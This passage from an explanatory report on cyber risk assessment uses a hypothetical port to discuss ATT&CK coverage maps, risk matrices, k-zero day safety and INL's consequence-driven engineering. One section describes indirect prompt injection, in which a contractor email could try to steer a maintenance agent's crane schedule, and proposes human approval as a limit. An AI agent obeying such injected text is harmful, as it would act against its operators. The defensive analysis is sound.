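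The approach also works badly when one flaw leads straight to the harm. If the port's crane controls were reachable from the internet and had a flaw that let anyone stop them, the attacker would not need to steal passwords or move through the network, so there would be hardly any later behaviour to detect.

### Scoring defences against techniques

A planner can use a catalogue of this kind to look for gaps. The US Department of Defense began doing so in 2015 with reviews of its network defences, now called DoDCAR. The Department of Homeland Security adapted the method for civilian agencies and named it .govCAR. Bokan and Santos (2021), in *Managing Cybersecurity Risk Using Threat Based Methodology for Evaluation of Cybersecurity Architectures*, set out the procedure:

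1. Choose a catalogue of attackers' actions. One from the National Security Agency has 186, grouped into six stages of an attack.
2. List the defences by general type, such as "firewall", rather than by product.
3. For each defence and each action, judge whether the defence can protect against the action, detect it or help with the response. The scores can be yes or no, or run from none to significant.
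4. Combine the defences into one coverage map for each of the three functions, keeping the highest score in each cell.
5. Colour the cells. In the published example, grey means no coverage, red limited, yellow moderate and green significant.

Reviewers can then lay a heat map over the coverage map that prioritizes actions by how often attackers use them and how many other actions would serve the same purpose. A grey cell under a common action is an obvious place to spend money.

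Protection and detection need separate scores because a defence can do one without the other. A firewall that discards all traffic of a certain type may stop an attack without recording the attempt.

Here is how the protection map might look for four techniques at the port, with scores from 0 (none) to 3 (significant):

| Technique | Firewall | Login with a second code | Network divided into sealed sections | Combined |
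| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploit a flaw in the booking website | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Log in with a stolen password | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Move from the office to the crane controls | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Encrypt the cargo database | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The gap is in the last row, and the port might fill it with offline backups. These don't prevent encryption, so they would not improve the protection map. Whether they would improve another score depends on the scoring scheme. CISA (2020), the US agency that runs .govCAR, lists recovery among the functions it scores. Bokan and Santos report that the reviews used only protection, detection and response, and that response meant supplying data for use after an attack. Backups would score poorly under that definition, although they may be the port's best answer to ransomware.

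Bokan and Santos illustrate the method with mobile phones. With only the software that manages an organisation's phones, many cells in the map were red. When they added software that detects threats and software that vets apps, most of the map turned green. The combined map keeps the highest score for each cell, so the improvement came from tools that covered different cells well. None of the three tools covered the first three stages of an attack.

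FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, has used the same scoring to decide which security requirements matter most. Its *Threat Based Risk Profiling Methodology* rates each requirement in the programme's middle tier against each action in the National Security Agency's catalogue.

### What a coverage map can hide

The share of green cells is a poor measure of safety. Suppose an attack on the cranes needs one technique from each of three columns, and each column has four techniques, giving 4³ = 64 possible routes. If the port blocks three techniques in every column, 9 of the 12 cells (75%) turn green, but one route stays open. If it blocks all four techniques in a single column, only 4 cells (33%) turn green, but every route is closed.

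This works only if the column is complete, which no catalogue can guarantee. *Threat Modeling for Optimal Enterprise Protections Against Known Cybersecurity Threats* describes a later version of the architecture review that uses ATT&CK. This version scores defences only against threats that somebody has already observed. ATT&CK includes some techniques that security researchers published before any attacker was known to have used them. But Strom and colleagues acknowledge that victims never publicly report the vast majority of the incidents they discover.

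The techniques reported also depend on who collects the data. In Cyentia's 22 sources, 36% of ATT&CK's techniques and 85% of its sub-techniques never appeared. Companies that manage security for clients or respond to break-ins reported two to three times as many different techniques as sources that relied only on automated sensors or public information. Some of the missing techniques may be rare and others may be hard to see, but a heat map based on these reports would give both low priority.

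A green cell may also be wrong. The reviewers score a type of defence, so the port's firewall gets the same rating as any other, even if a technician switched off half its rules last year. Covering one way of carrying out a technique also does not cover the others. Strom and colleagues give the example of a common Windows command that displays a computer's network settings. A defender could record every use of it and still miss an intruder who got the same information with a different command. Raising an alarm at each use would not help much either, because technicians routinely use the command for legitimate work.

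Strom and colleagues therefore call full coverage of ATT&CK unrealistic and warn against treating it as a checklist. They recommend a cycle of gathering intelligence, building defences, testing them and improving them. A useful test for the port would be to hire a team to imitate the techniques in its green cells and see which ones its staff notice. If the staff missed some, the port would learn more from that than from another round of scoring.

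### AI systems as part of the attack surface

MITRE designed ATT&CK around computers and networks. Its companion catalogue, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems, such as a company's chatbot or an agent that handles its orders. ATLAS includes two tactics that ATT&CK lacks, as CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* explains. One is gaining access to a model, since someone with a copy of its weights can do much more than someone who can only send it questions. The other is preparing an attack on a model, for instance by practising on a similar one.

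ATLAS grew from 66 techniques in September 2025 (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025) to about 101 by May 2026. MITRE now updates it every month, and much of the new material concerns AI agents (Cunningham and Dotter, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, 2026). Each technique has a maturity label showing how much evidence there is for it. The label "feasible" means that the technique has worked in research. Planners can filter by maturity to include or leave out attacks that no criminal is known to have tried.

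MITRE has also used ATLAS to look for techniques that attackers rely on repeatedly, since blocking one of those could disrupt several attacks. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) did this for attacks involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, by mapping each step to a technique.

The NCSC judged in 2025 that the growing use of AI in critical infrastructure "almost certainly" increases the attack surface. Companies are connecting AI to their data, other systems and operational technology. Attackers can already use an AI system to reach whatever it is connected to, through ordinary software flaws, compromised suppliers or prompt injection. Prompt injection means giving a model text that makes it follow the attacker's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text somewhere the model will read it.

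If the terminal company's maintenance agent reads emails from contractors, someone could use any of those emails to try to influence the crane schedule. No patch will reliably fix this, because reading emails is the agent's job. The company can limit the damage by requiring a person to approve any change the agent proposes, and by not connecting the agent directly to the cranes.

The NCSC's assessment considered fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027, but in AISI's tests in 2026, models completed such attacks on simulated networks, though without active defenders. The NCSC's judgement about the attack surface depends instead on how many AI systems companies connect to their equipment and how much those systems can do without approval.

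### The UK National Risk Register

A coverage map can help the port choose between a firewall and an alarm. For choices between different kinds of risk, such as whether to fund cyber defence or flood barriers, the map is no help, and governments often place the risks on a grid of likelihood and impact instead.

The UK's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of a classified assessment. It has 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios, from pandemics to attacks on satellites. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) shows them on a five-by-five grid with these likelihood bands:

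| Band | Chance within the period |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Less than 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | More than 25% |

Assessors rate impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). They consider seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, essential services, the economy and security, and base the rating on the most severe consequences.

Each rating applies to a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst version of an event that assessors consider plausible. The likelihood of a cyber attack in the register is therefore the chance of a very damaging attack, whereas the chance that somebody will attack a British company this year is close to 100%.

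The 2026 edition of the UK's National Risk Register added cyber attacks on data centres, water systems and the police. All three have a likelihood of 5% to 25% and a moderate impact, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. A moderate impact means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 other casualties and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds. In the water scenario, destructive software leaves a company unable to see or control its equipment, and recovery could take several months.

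The words attached to numerical probability bands can still confuse readers. The government's guide calls a 5% to 25% chance of a pandemic "high", while Infosecurity Magazine describes the same band as "highly unlikely".

The government assesses malicious risks over two years, because they change faster, and other risks over five. A 10% chance over two years is about 5.1% a year, while the same chance over five years is about 2.1% a year. A cyber attack could therefore be about 2.5 times as likely next year as a flood in the same cell of the grid.

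### Cox's criticism

In his 2008 article "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?", Tony Cox argued that grids of likelihood and impact can mislead their users. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant who defends grids, lists the main objections. A grid can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, and it can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. It may also rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

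Suppose the port uses the UK's likelihood bands and puts any loss between $10 million and $100 million in impact band 4. It compares two risks over the next two years:

| | Theft of cargo data | Cranes stopped for a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood | 6% (band 4) | 4% (band 3) |
| Cost | $11 million (band 4) | $90 million (band 4) |
| Expected loss | $660,000 | $3.6 million |

The theft ranks higher because it is in a higher likelihood band and its $11 million loss is in the same impact band as the $90 million loss from the crane stoppage. But the expected loss from the stoppage is more than five times as large. Changing the colours of the cells, or the way the port adds up the scores, would not correct the order, because the theft is at least as high on both scales.

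*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox in which the grid in a US military safety standard ranks two fuel leaks in the wrong order.

Errors in likelihood and impact grids become more common when likely events are mild and unlikely ones are severe. A simple grid might rate likelihood and impact from 0 to 1 and count anything above 0.5 as high. A risk with one high rating is medium, and a risk with none is low.

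| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Grid rating | Likelihood × impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent nuisance | 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| Occasional disruption | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| Rare disaster | 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

In each row, likelihood and impact add up to 0.75. When two numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are close together, and those are the risks labelled low in this grid. Among risks with this sum, every medium risk is smaller than every low one. Someone who used the grid to pick the larger of a medium and a low risk would always be wrong, which is worse than the half they would get right by tossing a coin.

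*A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* points out that the least likely events in terrorism assessments often do the most harm. Cyber risks often follow the same pattern, with many small frauds and very few national blackouts. Grids can work well when likelihood and impact instead rise together, according to a passage quoted by Wolters Kluwer.

Cox also proposed a modest requirement that grids could still meet, called weak consistency. Eight to Late (2009), a blog on management, explains that every risk in the top category should be larger than every risk in the bottom one. A grid that meets this requirement can still put neighbouring risks in the wrong order, as the port's did, but it will not rate a trivial risk as critical while rating a disaster as negligible.

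Defenders of grids reply that a grid is meant to organise a discussion, not to calculate risk. The UK government asks panels from industry, charities, universities and local bodies to challenge its assessments, partly to avoid groupthink. At the port, staff arguing over whether a crane stoppage belongs in band 3 or band 4 might discover that nobody keeps spare controllers. Talbot adds that the grids Cox examined had poorly defined scales.

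Better definitions would not have helped in the port's example, because the boundaries were already exact and the error came from the width of the bands. The argument about discussion is stronger, but only if people stop using the grid once they start dividing a budget. The port could use the grid to decide which ten risks deserve a closer look, then compare those ten using its best estimates of probability and cost.

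### Why the likelihood axis suffers more

A month without cranes costs the port about the same whichever flaw the attacker used. Staff can estimate this cost from shipping contracts, wages and the price of diverting cargo. In UK government work on the railways, KPMG's *Economic impact of a systemic cyber incident rail sector scenario* similarly separates likelihood from impact, assessing the likelihood of an incident in its own section.

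Likelihood depends on how many ways in there are and how easily attackers can find them. Suppose the port knows of three ways to stop the cranes and gives each a 1% chance of success over two years. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, which is in band 3. If there are also 20 unlisted ways, each equally likely to succeed, the chance is 1 − 0.99²³, or 21%, in band 4. If AI then doubles the attackers' chance with each one, the total reaches 37%, in band 5, while the cost stays at $90 million throughout.

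Past attacks predict future attacks less reliably than past floods predict future floods, because attackers adapt. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security compared to that of chemical weapons* reports that, for the 2023 edition of the UK register, departments gave non-malicious risks a percentage but put malicious risks through a separate three-part assessment. The 2026 edition came out in July, before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in the autumn, so its two-year estimates may already be too low.

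Impact estimates can also be wrong, for instance if the port has overlooked something that its cranes and its fuel depot both depend on. They also depend on judgements about likelihood, because assessors exclude scenarios that seem too improbable before choosing a reasonable worst case. If AI makes it easy to attack several ports at once, a scenario they excluded in 2023 might now belong in the register, with a higher impact rating.

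The register's entry for a widespread digital outage shows how large the uncertainty can be. Infosecurity Magazine reports a likelihood from 1% to more than 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. These ranges cover 9 of the 25 cells, but the guide's grid shows the risk in only one.

The port could draw its own cyber risks as bars instead of dots. For the crane stoppage, the bar would span likelihood bands 3 to 5 and stay within impact band 4. Discussing the likelihood further would probably not shorten the bar much. The port might do better to reduce the $90 million impact, for example by keeping spare controllers or arranging for another port to take its most urgent cargo.

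## Counting the unknown vulnerabilities an attack would need

The port's staff cannot say how likely a crane stoppage is, because nobody knows how many unlisted ways into the port's systems exist. They may still be able to work out how many unknown flaws an attacker would need at once to stop the cranes. Cranes that an attacker can stop with one flaw are less secure than cranes that take three different flaws to stop.

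Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2010) turned this idea into a measure called k-zero day safety, where k is the smallest number of different zero-days that would give an attacker control of a chosen asset. *k-Zero Day Safety* (Wang, Jajodia and colleagues, 2013) simplified the model and added case studies. The method assumes that every service an attacker could reach over the network may have an unknown flaw, so it doesn't need to guess which flaws exist.

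### How the model works

The planner describes the network with four kinds of fact:

- Hosts are computers and network devices, including firewalls.
- Services are programs that accept connections from other hosts, such as a web server, or that restrict those connections.
- Privileges are levels of control over a host, from an ordinary user's up to full control.
- Connections show which hosts can send traffic to which. The planner includes connections that a firewall blocks, because an attacker who took over the firewall could open them.

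The model leaves out programs that only someone already on a host can use. There are too many to list, and an intruder can install more.

An attacker can exploit a zero-day in a service if the attacker has some privilege on a source host, that host is connected to the target host, and the target host runs the service. The attacker then gains the service's privileges on the target host, and may need another flaw to get full control. These are worst-case assumptions, since a real flaw might be harder to exploit or give the attacker less access.

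The result of one exploit can be a precondition of the next. An attack graph shows these links with arrows from preconditions to exploits and from exploits to their results. Each route from the attacker's starting position to the asset is a possible attack. Known but unpatched vulnerabilities also appear in the graph, but they aren't counted because the attacker doesn't have to discover them.

k = the smallest number of distinct zero-days on any route to the asset

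A flaw counts once however often it is used, so two computers running the same faulty program add one to the count. Taking full control of a host adds nothing if the service running on it is not isolated, because whoever controls the service already controls the host. An asset with a k of 2 can withstand any single zero-day, but some pair of zero-days would defeat it.

### One network under two firewall policies

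In Wang and colleagues' main example network, host 0 belongs to an outside attacker. Host 1 runs a web server and ssh, a remote login service. Host 2, the asset to be protected, runs only ssh. The main firewall lets outsiders reach host 1 but not host 2, while host 1 can reach host 2. None of the services has a known vulnerability, so a scanner that checks for known flaws would rate the network as safe.

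Host 1 also has its own firewall program, which accepts every connection under policy 1 and allows ssh only from approved addresses under policy 2.

| Route to host 2 | Zero-days needed under policy 1 | Zero-days needed under policy 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Through the web server on host 1 | Web server and ssh (2) | Web server and ssh (2) |
| Through ssh on host 1 | ssh, used twice (1) | Host 1's firewall program and ssh (2) |
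| Through the main firewall | Main firewall and ssh (2) | Main firewall and ssh (2) |
| k | 1 | 2 |

The scanner would give the administrator no reason to adopt the extra rules in policy 2, but without them an attacker needs only one flaw in ssh to take over host 2.

Read literally, the published formula gives an unintended result when the attacker has to take a further step to get full control of host 2. On each route, it counts the largest set of exploits in which no two are directly related. Wang and colleagues relate the final step to the ssh exploit on host 2 but not to the one on host 1, so the formula counts two flaws on the ssh route and gives both policies the same score. Treating a chain of related exploits as one group gives the intended answer of 1.

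### Calculating k for a large network

A person can find k by hand in a network of three hosts. Wang and colleagues proved that finding k is NP-hard for networks in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The running time of their exact algorithm can grow exponentially with the size of the attack graph.

Checking whether k is at least some small number is much easier. To test whether k is at least 3, an algorithm follows routes from the attacker's starting position and abandons each one once it uses three distinct zero-days. If no route reaches the asset before then, k is at least 3. A faster exact method finds the shortest path through a simplified graph, but it is for networks where most attack steps depend on controlling only one other host and the same flaw recurs only on nearby hosts.

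These algorithms need the complete attack graph, which may be too large to build. *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, by Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues, describes how to build only the parts that the search needs. Their threshold test took about 20 seconds on a graph with 80,000 nodes. A second algorithm keeps only the most promising partial routes and returns an upper limit on k. In tests on graphs of up to 341 nodes, the algorithm's coarsest setting gave a limit about 1.4 times the true value.

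Overestimating k makes a network look safer than it is. In Albanese and colleagues' analysis of the network with the open ssh service, the upper limit was 2, although the true k is 1. A planner deciding whether a network is safe enough should therefore rely on the threshold test.

### Precautions that do not raise k

Some common precautions leave k unchanged or even lower it. Wang and colleagues show this with several small invented networks.

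| Change | k before | k after | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run different software on three parallel web servers | 2 | 2 | The attacker needs only one of them |
| Leave an unnecessary remote-access service running | 4 | 4 | A zero-day in it replaces a zero-day in a firewall |
| Leave the same service running with a known flaw | 4 | 3 | That step no longer needs a zero-day |
| Put a backup server beside the original | 2 | 2 | The same flaw opens both |
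| Put the backup where known flaws lead to it, and connect it to the original | 2 | 1 | The backup becomes a shortcut |
| Put the backup behind another service | 2 | 3 | The attacker has to break that service too |
| Move a computer behind another firewall | 3 | 2 | Its new position gives it a connection to a server near the asset |

In the last case, Wang and colleagues give the starting value as 2, but the routes they list need three different zero-days.

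A backup's effect on k also depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker must reach every copy of the port's container records to destroy them, but only one copy to steal them. The port should calculate k separately for each goal.

For a network with several assets, Wang and colleagues average k across the assets, weighted by each asset's value. The average can hide a serious weakness. If the cranes account for 90% of the value and have a k of 1, and an archive accounts for the other 10% and has a k of 11, the average is 2. One zero-day could still stop the cranes, so the port should look at each asset's k.

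### What another layer is worth

The method assumes that an attacker is much less likely to have two suitable zero-days than one. Wang and colleagues reason that each zero-day works only until someone discloses and fixes the flaw, so an attacker should rarely have several for the same network at once. But the flaws in RAND's collection stayed private for years on average, long enough for a patient attacker to collect several. Stuxnet, a worm that attacked industrial controllers, used four zero-days to spread.

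Wang and colleagues do not commit to a probability model. The simplest one assumes that the attacker has a working zero-day for each layer with the same probability p, independently of the other layers. The attacker then gets through one layer with probability p and through two with probability p², so adding the second layer multiplies the attacker's chance of success by p. The values of p below are illustrative, not measured.

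| p | One layer | Two layers | Three layers | Reduction from each added layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.25% | 0.0125% | 20-fold |
| 0.2 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 5-fold |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 2-fold |

If cheap AI discovery raised p from 0.05 to 0.5, an attack on two layers would succeed 1 time in 4 instead of 1 in 400. The port would need nine layers to bring the attack's chance of success below 1 in 400.

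Extra layers could nevertheless become more worth buying as p rises. If an attacker makes one attempt to cause the $90 million crane stoppage, a second layer reduces the expected loss by about $4.3 million at p = 0.05, and a third by only $0.2 million. At p = 0.5, the second layer saves $22.5 million and the third $11.25 million. The port would then have reason to spend more on layers, even though each one stops a smaller share of attacks. The saving from a second layer is proportional to p − p², so it peaks at p = 0.5 and falls to $8.1 million at p = 0.9.

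Real networks often gain less than the table suggests, because an attacker can choose between routes. Under policy 2 in Wang and colleagues' network, the attacker needs a flaw in ssh and a flaw in any one of three other things: the web server, host 1's firewall program or the main firewall. If all these flaws are independent, the chance of success is

p × (1 − (1 − p)³)

At p = 0.05 this is 0.71%, compared with 5% under policy 1, so policy 2 cuts the risk sevenfold rather than twentyfold. At p = 0.5 it is 44%, compared with 50% under policy 1, so policy 2 barely reduces the risk even though k is still twice as high.

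Nobody has measured p for a network like the port's, but AI is probably raising it by making flaws easier to find. In Irregular's tests of zero-day discovery in real systems, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on hard tasks 39% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 17%. Multiple layers also require the attacker to join exploits together. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, report that Claude Mythos Preview could combine partial exploits into complete attacks. However, *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that building a working chain of exploits does not become as easy as finding possible flaws. Since p is the chance of having an exploit that works on this particular network, it may rise more slowly than the number of flaws found.

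### When layers fail together

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that probabilities can be multiplied in this way only if the layers fail independently. They might not if they share software. In *Network Diversity* (2016), Zhang, Wang and colleagues assume a 0.08 chance that an attacker can exploit a given product, and a 0.9 chance that the exploit works again on another host with the same product. An attack on two hosts in sequence then succeeds with probability 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 if they run different products, and 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.072, about eleven times as high, if they run the same one. The 0.08 comes from a standard severity score rather than observed attacks, so the comparison is more useful than the absolute figures.

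The value of k already allows for this if the planner knows about the shared product, but it doesn't allow for differences between attackers. Suppose nine attackers in ten have a 1% chance of holding a zero-day for any given layer, and the tenth has a 41% chance. The average is 5%, but the chance that a randomly chosen attacker can break two layers is 1.7%, nearly seven times the 0.25% in the table. Almost all of that risk comes from the one capable attacker, so p should be the probability for the attacker the port is worried about, not an average.

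Other errors come from facts missing from the graph. Suppose the port's staff believe the only way from the internet to the crane controls is through the booking website, then a firewall, then the controller itself. If breaching each one takes a different zero-day, k is 3.

| What the staff overlooked | What the attacker still has to break | True k |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The website and the firewall contain the same faulty component | That component and the controller | 2 |
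| A stolen password opens an office computer to outsiders | The firewall and the controller | 2 |
| The crane maker's modem connects directly to the controllers | The controller | 1 |
| A dishonest technician already has permission to operate the controllers | Nothing | 0 |

Three of these four mistakes involve no undiscovered software flaw. Stolen passwords deserve particular attention because attackers so often log in with valid accounts.

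In a longer version of the 2010 paper, Wang, Singhal and colleagues let the planner represent an insider or a user's mistake by giving the attacker some privileges at the start. They treat a trust relationship between two computers as a shortcut, like a known vulnerability. But the model doesn't show which employees might turn against the port. If the planner assumes a hostile insider on every host, every asset has a k of 0 and no precaution makes any difference. The port could instead calculate k once for an outsider and once for each job that comes with access to the crane network.

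Unmapped connections are harder to allow for because nobody knows where to put them in the attack graph. An automatic scan can find many connections, but it misses those that a firewall currently blocks, so Wang and colleagues want planners to examine each host's settings as well. *Cyber Deception against Zero-day Attacks* (2023) represents a zero-day as an extra link that only the attacker can see. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) reports simulations in which defenders could check only a random subset of an attack graph, for example 75% of its nodes, while the attacker knew all of it. Their defences performed worse than with full knowledge.

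The port could test its graph by adding one imaginary connection at a time and recalculating k. If one extra link between an office computer and the cranes would reduce k from 3 to 1, the staff should physically check that no such link exists.

### Measuring diversity

If reused flaws make attacks easier, the port might try to buy different products for different layers. Zhang and colleagues developed three measures of how varied a network is.

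One measure of product diversity adapts a formula that ecologists use for species. If four servers are split evenly between two products, the effective number of products is 2. If three servers run one product and the fourth runs the other, it is only about 1.75. Dividing by the number of servers gives scores of 0.5 and 0.44. The measure is easy to calculate but doesn't account for which servers lie on the path to an important asset.

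The second measure is closer to k:

diversity = fewest distinct products on any route / fewest steps on any route

In the example, some route to the asset involves only two distinct products, and the shortest route has three steps. The score is 2/3, so changing products could at best raise the number of different flaws needed from two to three.

The third measure estimates the probability of a successful attack over all routes together, so it can show when variety increases the risk. Suppose the port has two booking servers, and an attacker can reach the office network through either one. Under Zhang and colleagues' assumptions, the attacker has a 7.9% chance of breaking into at least one server if both run the same product. If they run different products, the chance is 15.4%, because a flaw in either product is enough. The port would be safer using one product for both servers and a different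 one for the firewall behind them. The value of k would be the same whether the servers ran the same product or different ones, since one zero-day is enough to get past them.

Products with different names can share the same flaws. Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of the Chrome browser published nine minutes apart and found changes in 9,338 of roughly 75,000 files. Most files were the same, and a flaw in any of those could affect both versions. *Improving ICS Cyber Resilience through Optimal Diversification of Network Resources* (2018) accounts for similar vulnerabilities in different products when measuring the diversity of industrial control systems, which is the relevant case for the cranes.

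*Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) derives conditions under which diversity improves security, reduces it or has no effect. The survey *Diversity-By-Design for Dependable and Secure Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that maximising a score may not improve security if the score is not valid.

### Using k to rank designs

Wang and colleagues can accept much of this criticism, because they offer k as a way to rank networks and not as a measure of absolute safety. In their example of two firewall policies, any set of zero-days that defeats policy 2 includes one in ssh, and that one alone would defeat policy 1. Policy 2 is therefore at least as safe, whatever p is and whether or not the flaws are independent. It may be only slightly safer, but the administrator can choose it without estimating any probabilities.

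The ranking is less reliable when two designs have different routes. Suppose one network has a single route that needs one zero-day, and another has three routes that each need two, with no flaw in common. The second network has the higher k, so it ranks as safer. This is correct at p = 0.05, where an attacker has a 5% chance against the first network and about a 0.7% chance against the second. At p = 0.5 the chances are 50% and 58%, so the first network is safer. Easier discovery of zero-days raises p, so it can reverse the ranking as well as reduce the value of each layer.

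Wang and colleagues also treat all zero-days as equally likely, although they acknowledge that some products have a better security record than others. A network is probably better protected if an attacker needs two zero-days (k = 2), one in a well-tested firewall and one in a well-maintained controller, than if the attacker needs three (k = 3), each in a different neglected program.

The case for k still rests on reasoning and invented networks. Wang and colleagues lacked the data to test it in practice, which would require records of attacks along with the firewall rules, user permissions and settings of the networks attacked. k is therefore most useful to the port for comparing changes to the same network. A change that forces the attacker to break something extra on an existing route, without opening a new route, is an improvement under any estimate of p. If a change also adds a connection,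 as a new backup server might, the port should compare the routes at both a low and a high value of p before paying for it.

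## Working backwards from the worst consequences

If an attacker is certain to get through each layer (p = 1), nine layers protect the port no better than one. Some planners start from that assumption. They decide which events the port could not tolerate, then look for ways to prevent them even when an intruder controls the software.

Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government research centre, has turned this idea into a procedure called Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE). *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025) describes how INL researchers spent years closing vulnerabilities in American energy systems and concluded that nobody could patch them all. They wanted a physical safeguard that would still work if patches failed.

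### The four phases of CCE

*CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020), the procedure's manual, tells the team to assume an attacker who already has every password, can reach the equipment in person, understands the industrial process and can pay for any experts and tools. The team begins by asking how much harm such an attacker could do, and leaves aside how likely the attack is.

1. Consequence prioritisation. Engineers and security staff agree how much harm would be unbearable and list events that would cause it. They drop any event that nobody could cause through computers, and score the rest.
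2. System-of-systems analysis. The team starts from the equipment that would have to misbehave and works backwards, collecting drawings, manuals, supplier contracts and lists of who has access.
3. Consequence-based targeting. The team takes the attacker's position and works out plausible ways to cause the event. It looks for choke points, which are steps that many routes share.
4. Mitigations and protections. A protection makes the event impossible to cause by computer. A mitigation helps staff to detect, contain or recover from an attack.

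Each event gets 0, 1, 3 or 5 points on six criteria. In the manual's example, the weights give

score = (3 × area + 3 × duration + 3 × breadth + 2 × integrity + 2 × safety + cost) / 70

Area is how much of the service stops, and duration is how long it stops. Breadth is how many devices the attack affects and how much outside help the repair would need. Integrity is whether the owner could trust the system after restoring it. The maximum score is 70 points. An organisation can change the weights to suit its priorities.

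Freeman and colleagues try the formula on an accident. A power failure at a new plant shut down the control system, and the pumps that lubricated a steam turbine did not start. The damage cost $12 million in repairs and $30 million in lost income. The event scored 38 points, or 54%. CCE teams study accidents because an attacker might be able to cause similar damage on purpose.

### The fuel depot

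Suppose the fuel company at the port decides that it cannot accept any event that endangers people or leaves customers without fuel for more than three days. Its team scores four candidates:

| Event | Area | Duration | Breadth | Integrity | Safety | Cost | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A storage tank overflows and catches fire | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 52 (74%) |
| All the pumps stop for four days | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 40 (57%) |
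| The air base receives the wrong fuel | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 34 (49%) |
| The company loses its customer accounts | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 (16%) |

These scores share a weakness with grids of likelihood and impact, in that a 5 for safety need not be five times as bad as a 1. If the team raised the weight for safety from 2 to 3, the second and third events would be only one point apart. The overflow would still come first, so the team starts there. The navy might have put the stopped pumps first, which is one reason armed forces also analyse their own missions.

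In the second phase, the team diagrams everything that affects the level in the tank. A sensor measures the level and sends it to a controller, which switches the pump off when the tank is full. The operators' screen shows the reading from the same sensor. If that reading is wrong, the controller will act on the wrong level, and the operators won't be able to tell from their screen.

The finished file would also help a saboteur. Freeman and colleagues advise restricting access to it, but think that not collecting the information would be more dangerous. They warn that harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined. If a company advertises for someone with experience of one maker's controllers, for instance, it probably uses those controllers. AI probably makes it easier to find and combine such facts, so the depot should check what its suppliers publish as well as what it publishes itself.

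In the third phase, the team could find dozens of routes, through the office network, the pump supplier or a dishonest technician. All of them end with the pump running when the tank is full, and the team can see this without finding every route. It also lists what an attacker would have to obtain first, such as the tank drawings, and asks whoever holds them to report unusual requests.

For the fourth phase, Freeman and colleagues suggest a float switch for this kind of tank. When the fuel reaches a set height, it lifts a float, which physically disconnects the pump from its power supply. The switch has no software or network connection, so no command can override it. No number of zero-days could make the tank overflow while the switch works, so an intruder would have to go to the tank and tamper with the float.

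The protection has to match how the tank is filled. A tanker at the quay usually unloads with its own pumps, so cutting power to the depot's pump would not stop the flow. The float would also have to close a valve on the inlet pipe, and an engineer would have to check that the sudden closure could not burst a hose. Freeman and colleagues want such a review before any change, because a new safety device can bring new risks.

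A float switch would not help with the second event on the list, and a faulty one could cause a stoppage. The depot would need mitigations for that event, such as a spare controller and a pump that staff can work by hand.

INL set out its assumptions in 2020, and AI has not made them out of date, because the manual already assumes that attackers have zero-days. AI does affect which remedies should come first, because Freeman and colleagues suggest ranking them partly by how difficult each attack would be and whether anyone has tried it. A utility that put off a repair in 2020 because the attack needed rare expertise should rank its remedies again.

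### Trials at utilities

INL started CCE in 2016 with $300,000 of its own research money. In the first test, at Florida Power and Light, researchers planned an attack as an adversary would, then identified engineering changes to stop it from spreading. Oberhaus reports that the trial succeeded and fundamentally changed how the company operated its digital systems, but does not list the changes.

In a later project, a large natural gas company wanted to know how an attacker could cut the flow of gas enough to affect power stations. The team examined thousands of miles of pipeline and narrowed the problem to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices, where the company could then concentrate its spending.

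By July 2025, INL had completed more than 35 training and security engagements with utilities and defence sites, and the programme had received over $40 million in federal funding since 2018. *Consequence-Driven Cyber-Informed Engineering (CCE)* (Bochman, 2019) also lists two electricity suppliers, CPS Energy and Dairyland Coop, and water projects in three states, but gives no results. The R&D World entry *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering* calls the early pilots "transformationally effective", but that is the developers' own description.

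All these accounts come from INL or its staff, and none measures how much safer a utility became. Serious attacks on utilities are too rare for a simple before-and-after count. INL could instead ask an independent team to try to cause the chosen event on a test copy of the equipment, once without the new protection and once with it.

### STPA-Sec and unsafe control actions

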